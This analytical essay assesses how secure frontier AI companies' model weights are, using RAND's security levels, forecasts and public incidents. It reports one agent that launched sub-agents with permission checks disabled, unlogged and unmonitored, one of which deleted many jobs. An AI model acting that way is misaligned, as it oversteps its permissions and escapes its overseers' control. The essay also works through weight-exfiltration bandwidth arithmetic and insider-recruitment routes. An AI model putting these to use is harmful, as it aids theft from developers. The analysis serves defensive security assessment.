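Other writers drew on different evidence. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, quoted a description of the leading companies as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an American firm that he credited with extraordinary inside access. The comparison can't be converted into a level, though it sounds much worse than SL2. One of the weaknesses he repeated from the report was that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze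 a data center, but RAND's levels don't cover sabotage. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* gave no level either. It cited a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the criminal charges against a former Google employee.

In August 2025, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that it was "impossible to say exactly" which level each frontier company had reached. The only placement they offered was Google's own statement, in its documentation for Gemini 2.5, that the model was "aligned with RAND SL2". That phrase is another likely source of confusion, because "RAND SL2" names the scale but could be misread as RAND's own rating of Google.

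None of these 2025 works credits RAND with an estimate of the companies' security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, called the companies' security "broadly equivalent" to RAND's SL3 and did not include Ladish's lower bound.

The table gives the two first-hand estimates, the automatic summary of Ladish's talk, and the Apollo Research member's judgment, which sets only an upper limit.

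| Date | Author | Wording | Stated basis | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | "somewhere between Security Level 2 and Security Level 3" | None for the range itself; he mentioned his past work at Anthropic and talks with RAND's authors | "Informed guess"; may vary between companies |
| Undated | EA Forum staff, automatic summary of Ladish's talk | "only at Security Level 2-3" | Ladish's talk | None; stated as fact |
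| January 2025 | Member of Apollo Research, in *Implications of the AI Security Gap* | "at least several years away" from a minimal SL5 | RAND's list of SL5 measures and the difficulty of adopting them | Personal opinion |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3"; a few perhaps starting SL4, some much lower | None for the levels; she described other figures as coming from contact with the companies | "My estimation"; not publicly stated anywhere |

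## How did the AI 2027 forecast arrive at SL2?

In *Security Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, on a scale adapted from RAND's, because he thought too many of their employees could access the weights. Ladish and Thiergart each gave a level without explaining how they had chosen it.

The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for the leading American AI company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and *AI 2027* lists experience there among the things that informed the scenario. Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. He cited no audit, interview or internal document to support his placement of the companies.

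### A different test from RAND's

Dean kept RAND's five classes of attacker but changed what a company must do to reach each security level. To reach weights security level 3 (WSL3), for example, a company needs a 95 percent chance of defeating an OC3 attacker who tries to steal the weights of a frontier model in under two months. RAND requires only that a system "can likely thwart" such an attacker.

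If a company's defenses would stop four out of five OC3 attacks, most people would say they are likely to stop one, so the company could reasonably claim SL3. On Dean's scale, it would be at WSL2.

The two-month limit favors the company. RAND gives OC3 attackers several months and OC4 attackers a year, so a theft that takes five months would count against the company under RAND's definition but not under Dean's. The limit makes some sense in a scenario where new models arrive every few months and old ones quickly lose their value. But it helps little if the company's main weakness is its own staff, since an employee with full access may need only hours to steal the weights. Dean's test is therefore harder to pass than RAND's for the weakness he thought decisive.

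*AI 2027* doesn't distinguish between the two scales. It puts OpenBrain at "RAND's SL2" in early 2026 and compares the company's security to that of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 people. RAND supplied the scale but didn't assign this rating or the "RAND SL2" rating in Google's documentation.

### What Dean assumed about the companies

Almost none of the premises behind the December 2024 placement has a source.

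| Premise | Support that Dean gave |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic were startups with "noteworthy but nonetheless early-stage" security efforts | None cited |
| Around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily research | Labeled an assumption |
| Key security measures relied on protocols such as Nvidia's confidential computing | None cited; "probably" |
| Insiders are difficult to defend against | RAND's classes of attacker, which put insiders in OC3 |
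| Google might be at WSL3 | It was a more established company |

The figure of 1,000 looks like a round number for a company's whole research staff. Dean also used it for the number of people at the leading US company with access to its research secrets. He didn't specify whether OpenAI and Anthropic had 1,000 such employees each or between them. More importantly, "interact with" could mean anything from sending a model questions through a restricted interface to copying the whole file, and only employees who can copy the file are a serious threat to the weights.

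The premise about confidential computing is puzzling, because RAND places that technology at SL4 and a company that relied on it would normally deserve credit. Dean may have meant that it does little to stop people with legitimate access. In the theft that *AI 2027* describes, the attackers use an insider's administrator credentials and then extract the encryption keys from a machine that Nvidia's technology is supposed to protect.

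For Google, Dean offered a "might" and no evidence about its defenses. Google itself claimed only alignment with SL2 for Gemini 2.5.

### A thousand possible thieves

If 1,000 people really could take the weights, Dean's conclusion would be hard to avoid. Suppose each of them has the same chance *p* of stealing the weights, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^1000. For that to be at least 95 percent, *p* can be no higher than 1 − 0.95^(1/1000), which is about 0.005 percent, or 1 in 19,500, and no employer knows its staff well enough to be that sure of them.

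Dean's guess about disloyalty is far above this limit. He assumed that about 0.5 percent of the employees with access to a US company's most valuable research secrets, or five in 1,000, were leaking them to China. If the same share of people with access to the weights were willing and able to steal them, a theft would be more than 99 percent likely at a company that gave 1,000 people access. To keep the risk below 5 percent, the company could give access to only ten people. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 20, which would put the risk at about 10 percent unless the company also made sure that no one could copy the weights on their own.

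But the 0.5 percent describes the wrong kind of insider for this test. Dean described it as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, and those spies worked for a foreign state. To reach WSL3, a company has to stop OC3 insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or one whom criminals have bribed. Dean's definition includes a "specific rate" at which OC3 attackers can compromise employees, but he never gave that rate, and the placement depends on it more than on any number he gave.

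An employee who is willing to steal the weights may also fail. If 1 employee in 200 is willing and the company's controls stop 99 out of 100 attempts, each employee's chance of a successful theft is 1 in 20,000, and a company with 1,000 such employees just passes the test. If the controls stop only 90 out of 100, the company's chance of a theft rises to about 39 percent. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic were at WSL2 or WSL3 therefore depended on how good their controls were, and Dean had only his impression that their efforts were at an early stage. That impression is plausible, because stopping 99 out of 100 attempts is very demanding when researchers handle the weights every day.

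As with Nevo's fifty employees, the relevant risk is the risk during an active recruitment campaign, which is higher than in an ordinary month. If one employee finds a gap in the controls, all the others may be able to exploit it too.

### Getting two terabytes out of the building

Dean thought the main challenge in reaching WSL3 was, broadly, to restrict the high-bandwidth internet connections that leave a data center. This fits his worry about insiders, because a disloyal employee still has to get a very large file past the company's defenses.

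The file is large, but a thief who copies it out over a month needs little bandwidth. Dean used 2 terabytes a month as his rough figure for a theft of weights. That averages 0.77 megabytes a second, about as much as one high-definition video stream. *AI 2027* puts the total outgoing capacity of a large data center at about 100 gigabytes a second, roughly 130,000 times more. A security team that looks only for unusual surges in traffic would have little chance of noticing the theft.

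A hard cap on outgoing data works better than watching for surges. To make stealing a 2-terabyte model take longer than two months, the company has to keep the total data leaving the protected machines below about 0.39 megabytes a second. It can't set that limit on a whole data center that serves customers, so it has to separate the machines that hold the weights from the connections that carry the answers. It can also cap how much each person may take out. Under RAND's example of one gigabyte a month per researcher, Dean's five disloyal employees would need 33 years to remove 2 terabytes between them, or a little over three years if they needed only a tenth of the file.

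The thieves in *AI 2027* face no such cap. They steal a model of about 3 terabytes in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes from some 25 servers. They keep each server's transfer rate below one gigabyte a second to avoid a major spike in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

Dean did not apply the two-month limit consistently in his published numbers. One of his tables lists a frontier model in December 2024 as 1 terabyte and another lists it as 2, but both give half a terabyte a month as the rate a thief would need. At that rate, stealing the smaller model takes two months and the larger one four. For December 2025 he listed a 4-terabyte model and a rate of 1 terabyte a month, which also comes to four months. These inconsistencies hardly affect the placement at WSL2, which he based on insiders, but they make his later levels harder to interpret.

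### What the security professionals answered

Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at two events run by FAR.Labs, which hosts AI safety work in Berkeley. The first was a workshop in November 2024, where 27 of the 30 attendees answered the questions. The second was an online session in January 2025 with ten participants.

| Statement or question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
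| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | November 2024 | 21 agreed, 4 neutral, 2 disagreed |
| No AI company will successfully adopt SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | November 2024 | 17 agreed, 5 neutral, 5 disagreed |
| With AI security as its top defense priority and over $100 billion, the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months | November 2024 | 6 agreed, 6 neutral, 15 disagreed |
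| Would the US government learn within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights in 2027? | January 2025 | 46.9 percent likely |
| If it learned that China had stolen a very capable hacking model, would it act urgently to reach SL5 within six months? | January 2025 | 32.8 percent likely |
| Will the Stargate computing cluster, or one of similar size, meet SL5 before 2028? | January 2025 | 41.5 percent likely |
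| Would a US government project with 200 top researchers include a spy or coerced person, even after screening? | January 2025 | 51 percent likely |

None of these questions was about the level any company had reached. Dean took the first result as a sign that current security was far from adequate against states. That is a fair reading of the participants' views, but Ladish and RAND had already reached the same conclusion, and it does not help decide between SL2 and SL3, since neither level is meant to stop states.

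Anonymous polls let people who work at AI companies give opinions that they may not be able to give under their own names. But anonymity also means that a reader can't tell how many of the 27 had ever seen an AI company's defenses. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also likely to take the danger more seriously than their colleagues do. Even if the 27 had been a random sample of security professionals, the margin of error on the 78 percent who expected a theft would be about 16 points either way. The January figures are even less reliable. If they are averages, which Dean did not specify, one participant changing an answer from 0 to 100 percent would move the result by ten points or more.

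Dean departed from the January answers. The participants gave a large computing cluster a 41.5 percent chance of meeting SL5 before 2028, but he forecast that the leading US project would reach WSL5 at about the end of 2027. He explained that AI progresses faster in the scenario and the government is more involved. That is a legitimate choice for a scenario, but it means the polls do not independently support the forecast's later dates.

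### From WSL2 to WSL5 in three years

Dean expected US companies to stay at WSL2 until 2026 because they had little reason to change. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had narrowed the gap between open models and the best secret ones, so the secret ones were less worth guarding. The companies also gained more from letting many employees work with the weights than from restricting access. He thought that in 2026 models would speed up AI research enough to make a lead over China valuable, and the companies would tighten security to protect it.

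He gave OpenBrain a score with a decimal for each date and rounded it down to a whole level.

| Date | Score | Level after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | WSL2 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | WSL2 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | WSL3 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | WSL3 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | WSL4 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | WSL5 |

Rounding down makes sense because a company that narrowly fails the test for level 3 is still at level 2. But the leading company's scores of 2.2 and 2.7 fall between levels 2 and 3, where Ladish had put most companies a year earlier, so the two men disagree less than "SL2" and "SL2 to SL3" suggest. Dean did not explain what a fifth of a level means, so the decimals are best read as rough indications of progress.

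In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches SL3 by the middle of 2026, and China steals its best model in February 2027. Dean wrote that the theft prompts OpenBrain to implement WSL4, but his table puts the company still at WSL3 in April and at WSL4 by August, presumably because he allowed some months for the work.

The dates from 2026 onward belong to one storyline, in which companies and countries race each other. In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The security level given for December 2024 does not depend on that storyline or those forecasts, because it describes what Dean believed was already true.

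Dean had not changed his figures for US companies by August 2026. The only correction he had added by then concerns China. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had noticed that DeepCent reaches WSL3 slightly earlier in the forecast than in the scenario, and the authors agreed but considered the gap too small to fix. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which Dean co-wrote, presents a new scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

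In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of their original scenario with events in areas such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, but not security levels. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to around 75 percent.

Dean tied the move to WSL3 to the growing value of the models, so slower progress should delay it. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches SL3 about 15 months after publication, in the middle of 2026. If progress ran at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, that would take 20 months, until about December. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published that month, relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale.

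## What public evidence can be used to check an estimate?

Ladish, Thiergart and Dean cited no public document about a company's defenses to support the levels they gave. Outsiders can check such an estimate against what the companies publish about their security, break-ins and accidents that have become public, and the record of stolen or leaked weights. Anthropic's documents are the most useful place to start, because they list the attackers the company tries to stop and some of the controls it uses.

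### Which attackers Anthropic tries to stop

Anthropic protects its more capable models under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. The name resembles SL3, but Anthropic wrote the standard for its own policy, and it covers a different set of attackers. In a May 2025 report on implementing the standard, Anthropic said the goal was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed those attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept nearly the same list. The middle column below applies RAND's definitions to this list, a comparison neither organization published.

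| Attacker | Place on RAND's scale | ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies | OC3 or below | In scope |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | OC3 | In scope |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | OC3 | Out of scope |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted techniques | No class of their own | In scope |
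| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | OC4 or OC5 | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Probably OC4 | Out of scope |

The most important gap between Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and SL3 concerns employees with access to the systems that process the weights. They are best placed to steal a model, and a system at SL3 has to be likely to stop them. A company that met only the ASL-3 standard would therefore fall short of SL3, but it would be well above SL2, which only requires stopping a lone professional with a budget of $10,000. Ladish also put most companies between SL2 and SL3.

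Until May 14, 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It now excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has recruited them. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard, which it did for Claude Opus 4 and described as a precaution. Anthropic may still have good defenses against the insiders it now excludes, but it no longer promises them, so an analyst can't cite the standard as evidence of them.

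Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company added in its next report that no other frontier developer could stop them either. Taken literally, that would put every frontier company below SL4, and below SL3 as well because of the insiders. Anthropic's admission about itself is better evidence than its claim about competitors, because it knows much less about their systems than its own.

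### What Anthropic says it has built

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls in May 2025 and described ten notable ones in February 2026. Several have a rough counterpart in RAND's benchmarks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* compared two of them, the limits on outgoing data and the approved-software rule, with those benchmarks.

| What Anthropic reports | Nearest item in RAND's benchmarks | What an outsider would still need to know |
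|---|---|---|
| Staff log in with hardware security keys | SL2 | Whether any accounts are exempt |
| A second employee approves each request for access to the weights | SL3, which requires several approvals for a full copy, one from a senior executive | How many people may ask and how many may approve |
| 5.2 percent of employees work in security or related roles (May 2025) | SL3, which requires two dozen people or 5 percent, whichever is larger | How many are in the related roles |
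| Network controls limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems | SL3 for throttled access; SL4 requires hardware limits | The actual limit |
| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | SL4 | Which exceptions remain |

Using one SL4 measure does not show that Anthropic meets SL4, and the missing details matter more than the names of the controls. In May 2025, Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. By February 2026, it wrote that they made stealing a model of several terabytes slower and easier to detect. That description fits a limit of 10 megabytes a second, which would let a thief remove a 2-terabyte model in a little over two days, as well as a limit of 0.1 megabytes a second, which would stretch the theft to more than seven months.

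The staffing figure is more precise, but it is only slightly above RAND's 5 percent threshold. At 5.2 percent, a company of 1,000 people has 52 in security and related roles, and it would fall below the threshold if RAND did not count three of them. A company with the same share would need more than 1,900 people to have the 100 specialists that SL4 requires.

Anthropic had published a longer list of planned controls in October 2024. It included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights and a formal insider threat program, both of which resemble SL3 measures that RAND considered urgent. It also included fake model weights, used as bait to reveal an intruder who touched them. Anthropic called the plan non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place, but did not say which. By May 2025 it reported using decoys of some kind.

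Outside certifications do not show whether a company's security would stop ten experienced criminals from stealing a model. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, checks how the company manages its security. Simulated attacks by outside experts come closer to RAND's test. Anthropic reported that it commissions them but gave no results.

Anthropic also keeps some weaknesses secret. In 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. According to the August blog post, the company again described ten controls for the weights but blacked out its caveats on six of them, without saying which six. This secrecy is sensible because a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it means outsiders can learn that a control exists without learning how much of the company it covers. Coverage matters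 because a company's security level depends on its least protected copy of the weights.

Some of those copies are in other companies' data centers. Anthropic's February inventory lists Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, as sold both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. According to the blog post, Anthropic's August report gave the uneven security of computing providers as one reason that protecting weights will get harder. To rate Anthropic properly, an analyst would need to know how secure the weakest provider is, which might have little to do with the security at Anthropic's own offices.

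Anthropic's admissions of failure give a better idea of how its controls work in practice. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, the company disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but it considered its standard of rigor insufficient for more capable ones.

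According to the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered these agents, and Anthropic found out about the incident only because of the damage. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

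The blog post does not say whether the cluster held model weights. The incident is still relevant to SL3, because an agent with an employee's permissions is in much the same position as an insider. A disloyal employee who used such an agent to copy data without deleting anything would have left less for the company to notice.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both committed to protecting their model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it compared includes a promise to protect the weights of more dangerous models from more sophisticated thieves. Such a promise is poor evidence of what a company has already done, especially if none of its models has officially reached the threshold at which the promise applies.

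OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further than most on one point by requiring extra security during development for models that reach "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, even if the company never releases them. That would protect research copies, which could otherwise be the weakest point. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details of these measures vague or missing. It also noted that an internal model might never go through the tests that would classify it as Critical. There is some evidence that OpenAI is adopting measures similar to Anthropic's approved-software rule and bandwidth limits, according to the essay, but OpenAI has published less about them.

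Google's claim that Gemini 2.5 was aligned with SL2 is more direct evidence, but it covers only one model from 2025. The model's actual protection may have been stronger, and the claim does not show that a lone professional hacker would fail to steal the weights.

### Break-ins and accidents

A public incident shows how a company handled a real attacker or a real mistake, which a list of controls can't show. But most known incidents involved systems far removed from those that store the weights.

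In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government. If they were right, an OC2 attacker or even an amateur could break into the messaging system. The intrusion did not test the defenses around the weights, though researchers' messages could help a later thief work out who handles the weights and where they are.

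The Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design was an insider, and therefore an OC3 attacker. The documents were far easier to remove than model weights. If they averaged 2 megabytes each, they totaled about one gigabyte, or one two-thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte model. Under a bandwidth limit that made stealing the model take two months, stealing the documents would take about 45 minutes.

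Anthropic accidentally exposed internal information twice in March 2026. First, a misconfigured content management system exposed information about Mythos Preview before its announcement. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*, which relays a report in Fortune, describes draft documents in publicly accessible cloud storage. Later that month, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software. According to Digital Applied, the code included 44 switches for unreleased features and references to unannounced models, and copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours.

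Neither account mentions weights among the exposed material. Anyone with a web browser could have taken it, so the same mistake with a folder of weights would have put Anthropic below even SL1 for that model. Anthropic's February report describes a control meant to prevent this by stopping anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. The March accidents are evidence that the company needs such a control, but they do not show whether it works.

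In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used Mythos Preview without permission. They exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the unauthorized access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what is probably the same incident, in which an unauthorized group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

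According to Anthropic, the contractors never had the weights. They could only send requests to the model, and RAND's levels do not cover misuse through an API. RAND would count their legitimate access as an insider's advantage, but nothing in the accounts suggests a large team or budget. The delay is the best evidence here about SL3, because a company at that level needs to notice when people with limited access go beyond it, and someone outside Anthropic noticed first.

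The incidents at Anthropic in 2026 do not show that it is less secure than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and a company that disclosed less could have as many failures without outsiders hearing of them.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, carried out the most deliberate of the known intrusions and disclosed it in October 2026. Its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral says the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

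Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said the agents never reached source code, customers' conversations with Claude or model weights. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told the Washington Post it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the same flaws.

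Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Chowdhary described it as part of Anthropic's authorized program for reporting security flaws. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral says it took as little data as possible.

Cathedral's size gives some indication of what class of attacker was sufficient. Four former engineers from the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded it, and Cyber Daily's *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (2026) reported its formation in July. A team of about four falls between RAND's OC2, a single professional, and OC3, a group of ten. Twelve hours is far less time than either would have. However, nobody has published what the agents cost to run or how long Cathedral spent building them, and a team working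 through a disclosure program has less reason to hide than a criminal.

A criminal group with the same access could use it to plan the theft of a model. It could search the personnel files for a badly paid engineer, check the meeting transcripts to see whether that engineer works with the weights, and then offer a bribe or send a convincing message in a manager's name. SL3 has to withstand both methods, and the intrusion made them easier for an OC3 attacker, so in that respect it counts against Anthropic.

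Whether the thief would then get the weights depends on defenses that Cathedral did not test. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of getting into the business systems, then a 30 percent chance of taking over an employee with access to the weights, and then a 10 percent chance of copying them past the second approver and the bandwidth limit. The theft would succeed 2.7 percent of the time. If the stolen files make entry certain and raise the chance of taking over an employee to 50 percent, the risk rises to 5 percent, so even after the breach the company would stop 19 out of 20 attempts.

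If the last defenses are weak and fail half the time, the same breach has a 25 percent chance of leading to theft. Most people would not say that such a system can likely stop an insider or a criminal group every time, particularly if several try. The percentages are invented, but in both cases an outsider would read the same news story about Cathedral's intrusion.

The agents did not reach the weights, but this is also weak evidence that Anthropic protects them well. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so the agents may never have tried. A more useful test would let an elite team start inside the company's systems and try to steal the weights.

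### Thefts and leaks

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Anthropic says that neither the contractors nor Cathedral reached any weights in the 2026 incidents, and the material it accidentally exposed in March of that year consisted of documents and code.

RAND cited leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights, but both developers had already given copies to outsiders. Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023 someone posted them online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems, so they are not evidence that a hacker could take the weights from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.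 They do show how quickly a company can lose control of its weights once someone else has a copy, which is relevant to companies that run their models on other companies' computers.

In distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers through ordinary access and trains another model on them, which transfers some of the abilities without the weights. According to the blog post, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. A company could suffer many such attacks and still be at SL3, since RAND's levels cover only the weights. But Anthropic expects its defenses against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive by closing off a cheaper way to copy a model's abilities.

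## Did assessments made through 2026 move the estimate?

Assessments made after May 2025 moved the estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic toward SL3, but not beyond it. A guess in an August 2025 blog post placed OpenAI slightly above SL2. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both companies at or just below SL3. Both judgments fall within the range Ladish gave in February 2024.

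### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two unnamed people familiar with the matter disclosed the December 2026 rating. According to Faisal, who relayed the Financial Times report, they put both companies "at or just below" level 3 on RAND's scale. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

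Anthropic disputed how the report characterized the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. If RAND did carry them out, it had by then rated named companies, which it did not do in its 2024 report. Anthropic's objection is fair, but it does not show that the rating is too low, because an assessor without access will miss exceptions to a company's announced controls as well as controls it keeps secret.

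"At or just below" could mean that both companies had reached SL3, that only one had, or that neither had. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, dropped the word "just" and wrote that the assessments placed both companies "at or below" level 3. The article's subheading puts both below level 3, which is Rosen's view but not quite what the two unnamed people said.

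Neither Faisal nor Mehta lists the measures that the companies lacked, but Rosen's recommendations suggest what some of them were. She wanted the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. RAND requires strict limits on access from SL3 upward, and Dean had blamed broad access when he put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2. But RAND requires near-complete isolation from outside networks only at SL5. Rosen's list therefore probably mixes what the companies still needed for SL3 with what they would need to stop China.

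The August 2025 guess about OpenAI had much less support. It comes from *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that scores AI companies on safety. The post examined what four companies said about protecting models that might help extremists make biological weapons. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but didn't say which attackers it could stop. The post gave "slightly above SL2" as a guess, without evidence. An automatic summary on the EA Forum shortened this to "≈SL2", which removed the suggestion that OpenAI was above that level.

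AI Lab Watch did not assign Anthropic a security level. It considered SL3 appropriate for the models of the time, and accepted that Anthropic's security would be adequate if the company could stop organized criminals and corporate spies. But it doubted Anthropic's claim that it could, because the company's standard excludes employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. There are probably many such employees, and a hacker who takes over one of their accounts can do whatever that employee can, so a company that cannot stop these insiders may also be unable to stop many outsiders.

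This argument applies strongly to a company that relies on passwords, but less to one that requires hardware security keys, as Anthropic does, because a disloyal employee can use the key and a distant hacker usually can't. A hacker who controls an employee's laptop might still wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session. Anthropic could therefore be better at stopping criminals than at stopping its own staff, but the gap may be narrower than its standard implies.

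### Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers

Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it had implemented SL2 security for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that might have dangerous biological capabilities. AI Lab Watch found this "totally credible", although the company offered no justification. It also thought SL2 was too weak for such a model. A company has little reason to understate its security, so the claim is some evidence that Google DeepMind was not yet confident it had reached SL3. The claim does not cover any progress the company made in 2026.

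xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed more than Google DeepMind did. It said its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Taken at face value, that covers the criminal groups in OC3, and perhaps disloyal employees too. AI Lab Watch called the claim "very implausible" because few technology companies are that secure, even Google did not claim to be, and xAI had published nothing to support it. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok.

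The leaked conversations are weak evidence about weight security, because a company can store its weights on different systems. The lack of published support is a better reason for doubt. AI Lab Watch did not give xAI a level, and its doubts are compatible with SL1, SL2 or something in between.

Broader safety grades are a poor measure of security levels. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. The index covers six domains, including governance and risk assessment, so a company can fall in the ranking without any change in how it protects its weights.

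A low security level would also matter less for DeepSeek than for OpenAI, because anyone can download the weights that DeepSeek publishes. The level would matter only for models that DeepSeek has not released.

### Judgments about the whole industry

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from about May 2026, gives the year's clearest rating of the industry as a whole. It calls the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but does not explain the basis for that rating or say which companies it covers. Its examples come almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic.

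The essay also contains a harsher judgment, that the incidents at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 "demonstrate a low baseline security posture". Both descriptions can be true of a company that guards its weights much better than its documents and its contractors' accounts. But then "broadly equivalent to SL3" can apply only to the systems that hold weights, and in the essay it describes the companies' security in general.

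The essay describes some of the companies' measures, such as Anthropic's approved-software rule, as closer to SL4, but still places the companies at about SL3.

Models that companies use only internally make any rating of a whole company harder. The essay lists several kinds:

- versions without safeguards, which staff use for research and testing
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the behavior
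- versions fine-tuned on, for example, biological data to find out how dangerous a model could become

Each of these is another set of weights to protect, and a thief might prefer a version without safeguards to the commercial one. A company meets SL3 only if it protects every dangerous set at that level. Outsiders can't easily check this, even at Anthropic, whose public inventory appears to group such variants under the name of the model they came from.

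Other industry-wide judgments fit almost any level below SL5. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described security as varying between developers and possibly too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, states that current best practices at frontier AI organizations "do not reach SL5", which would be true of a company at SL2 or SL4. It also thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless something changes.

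### RAND's report on research secrets

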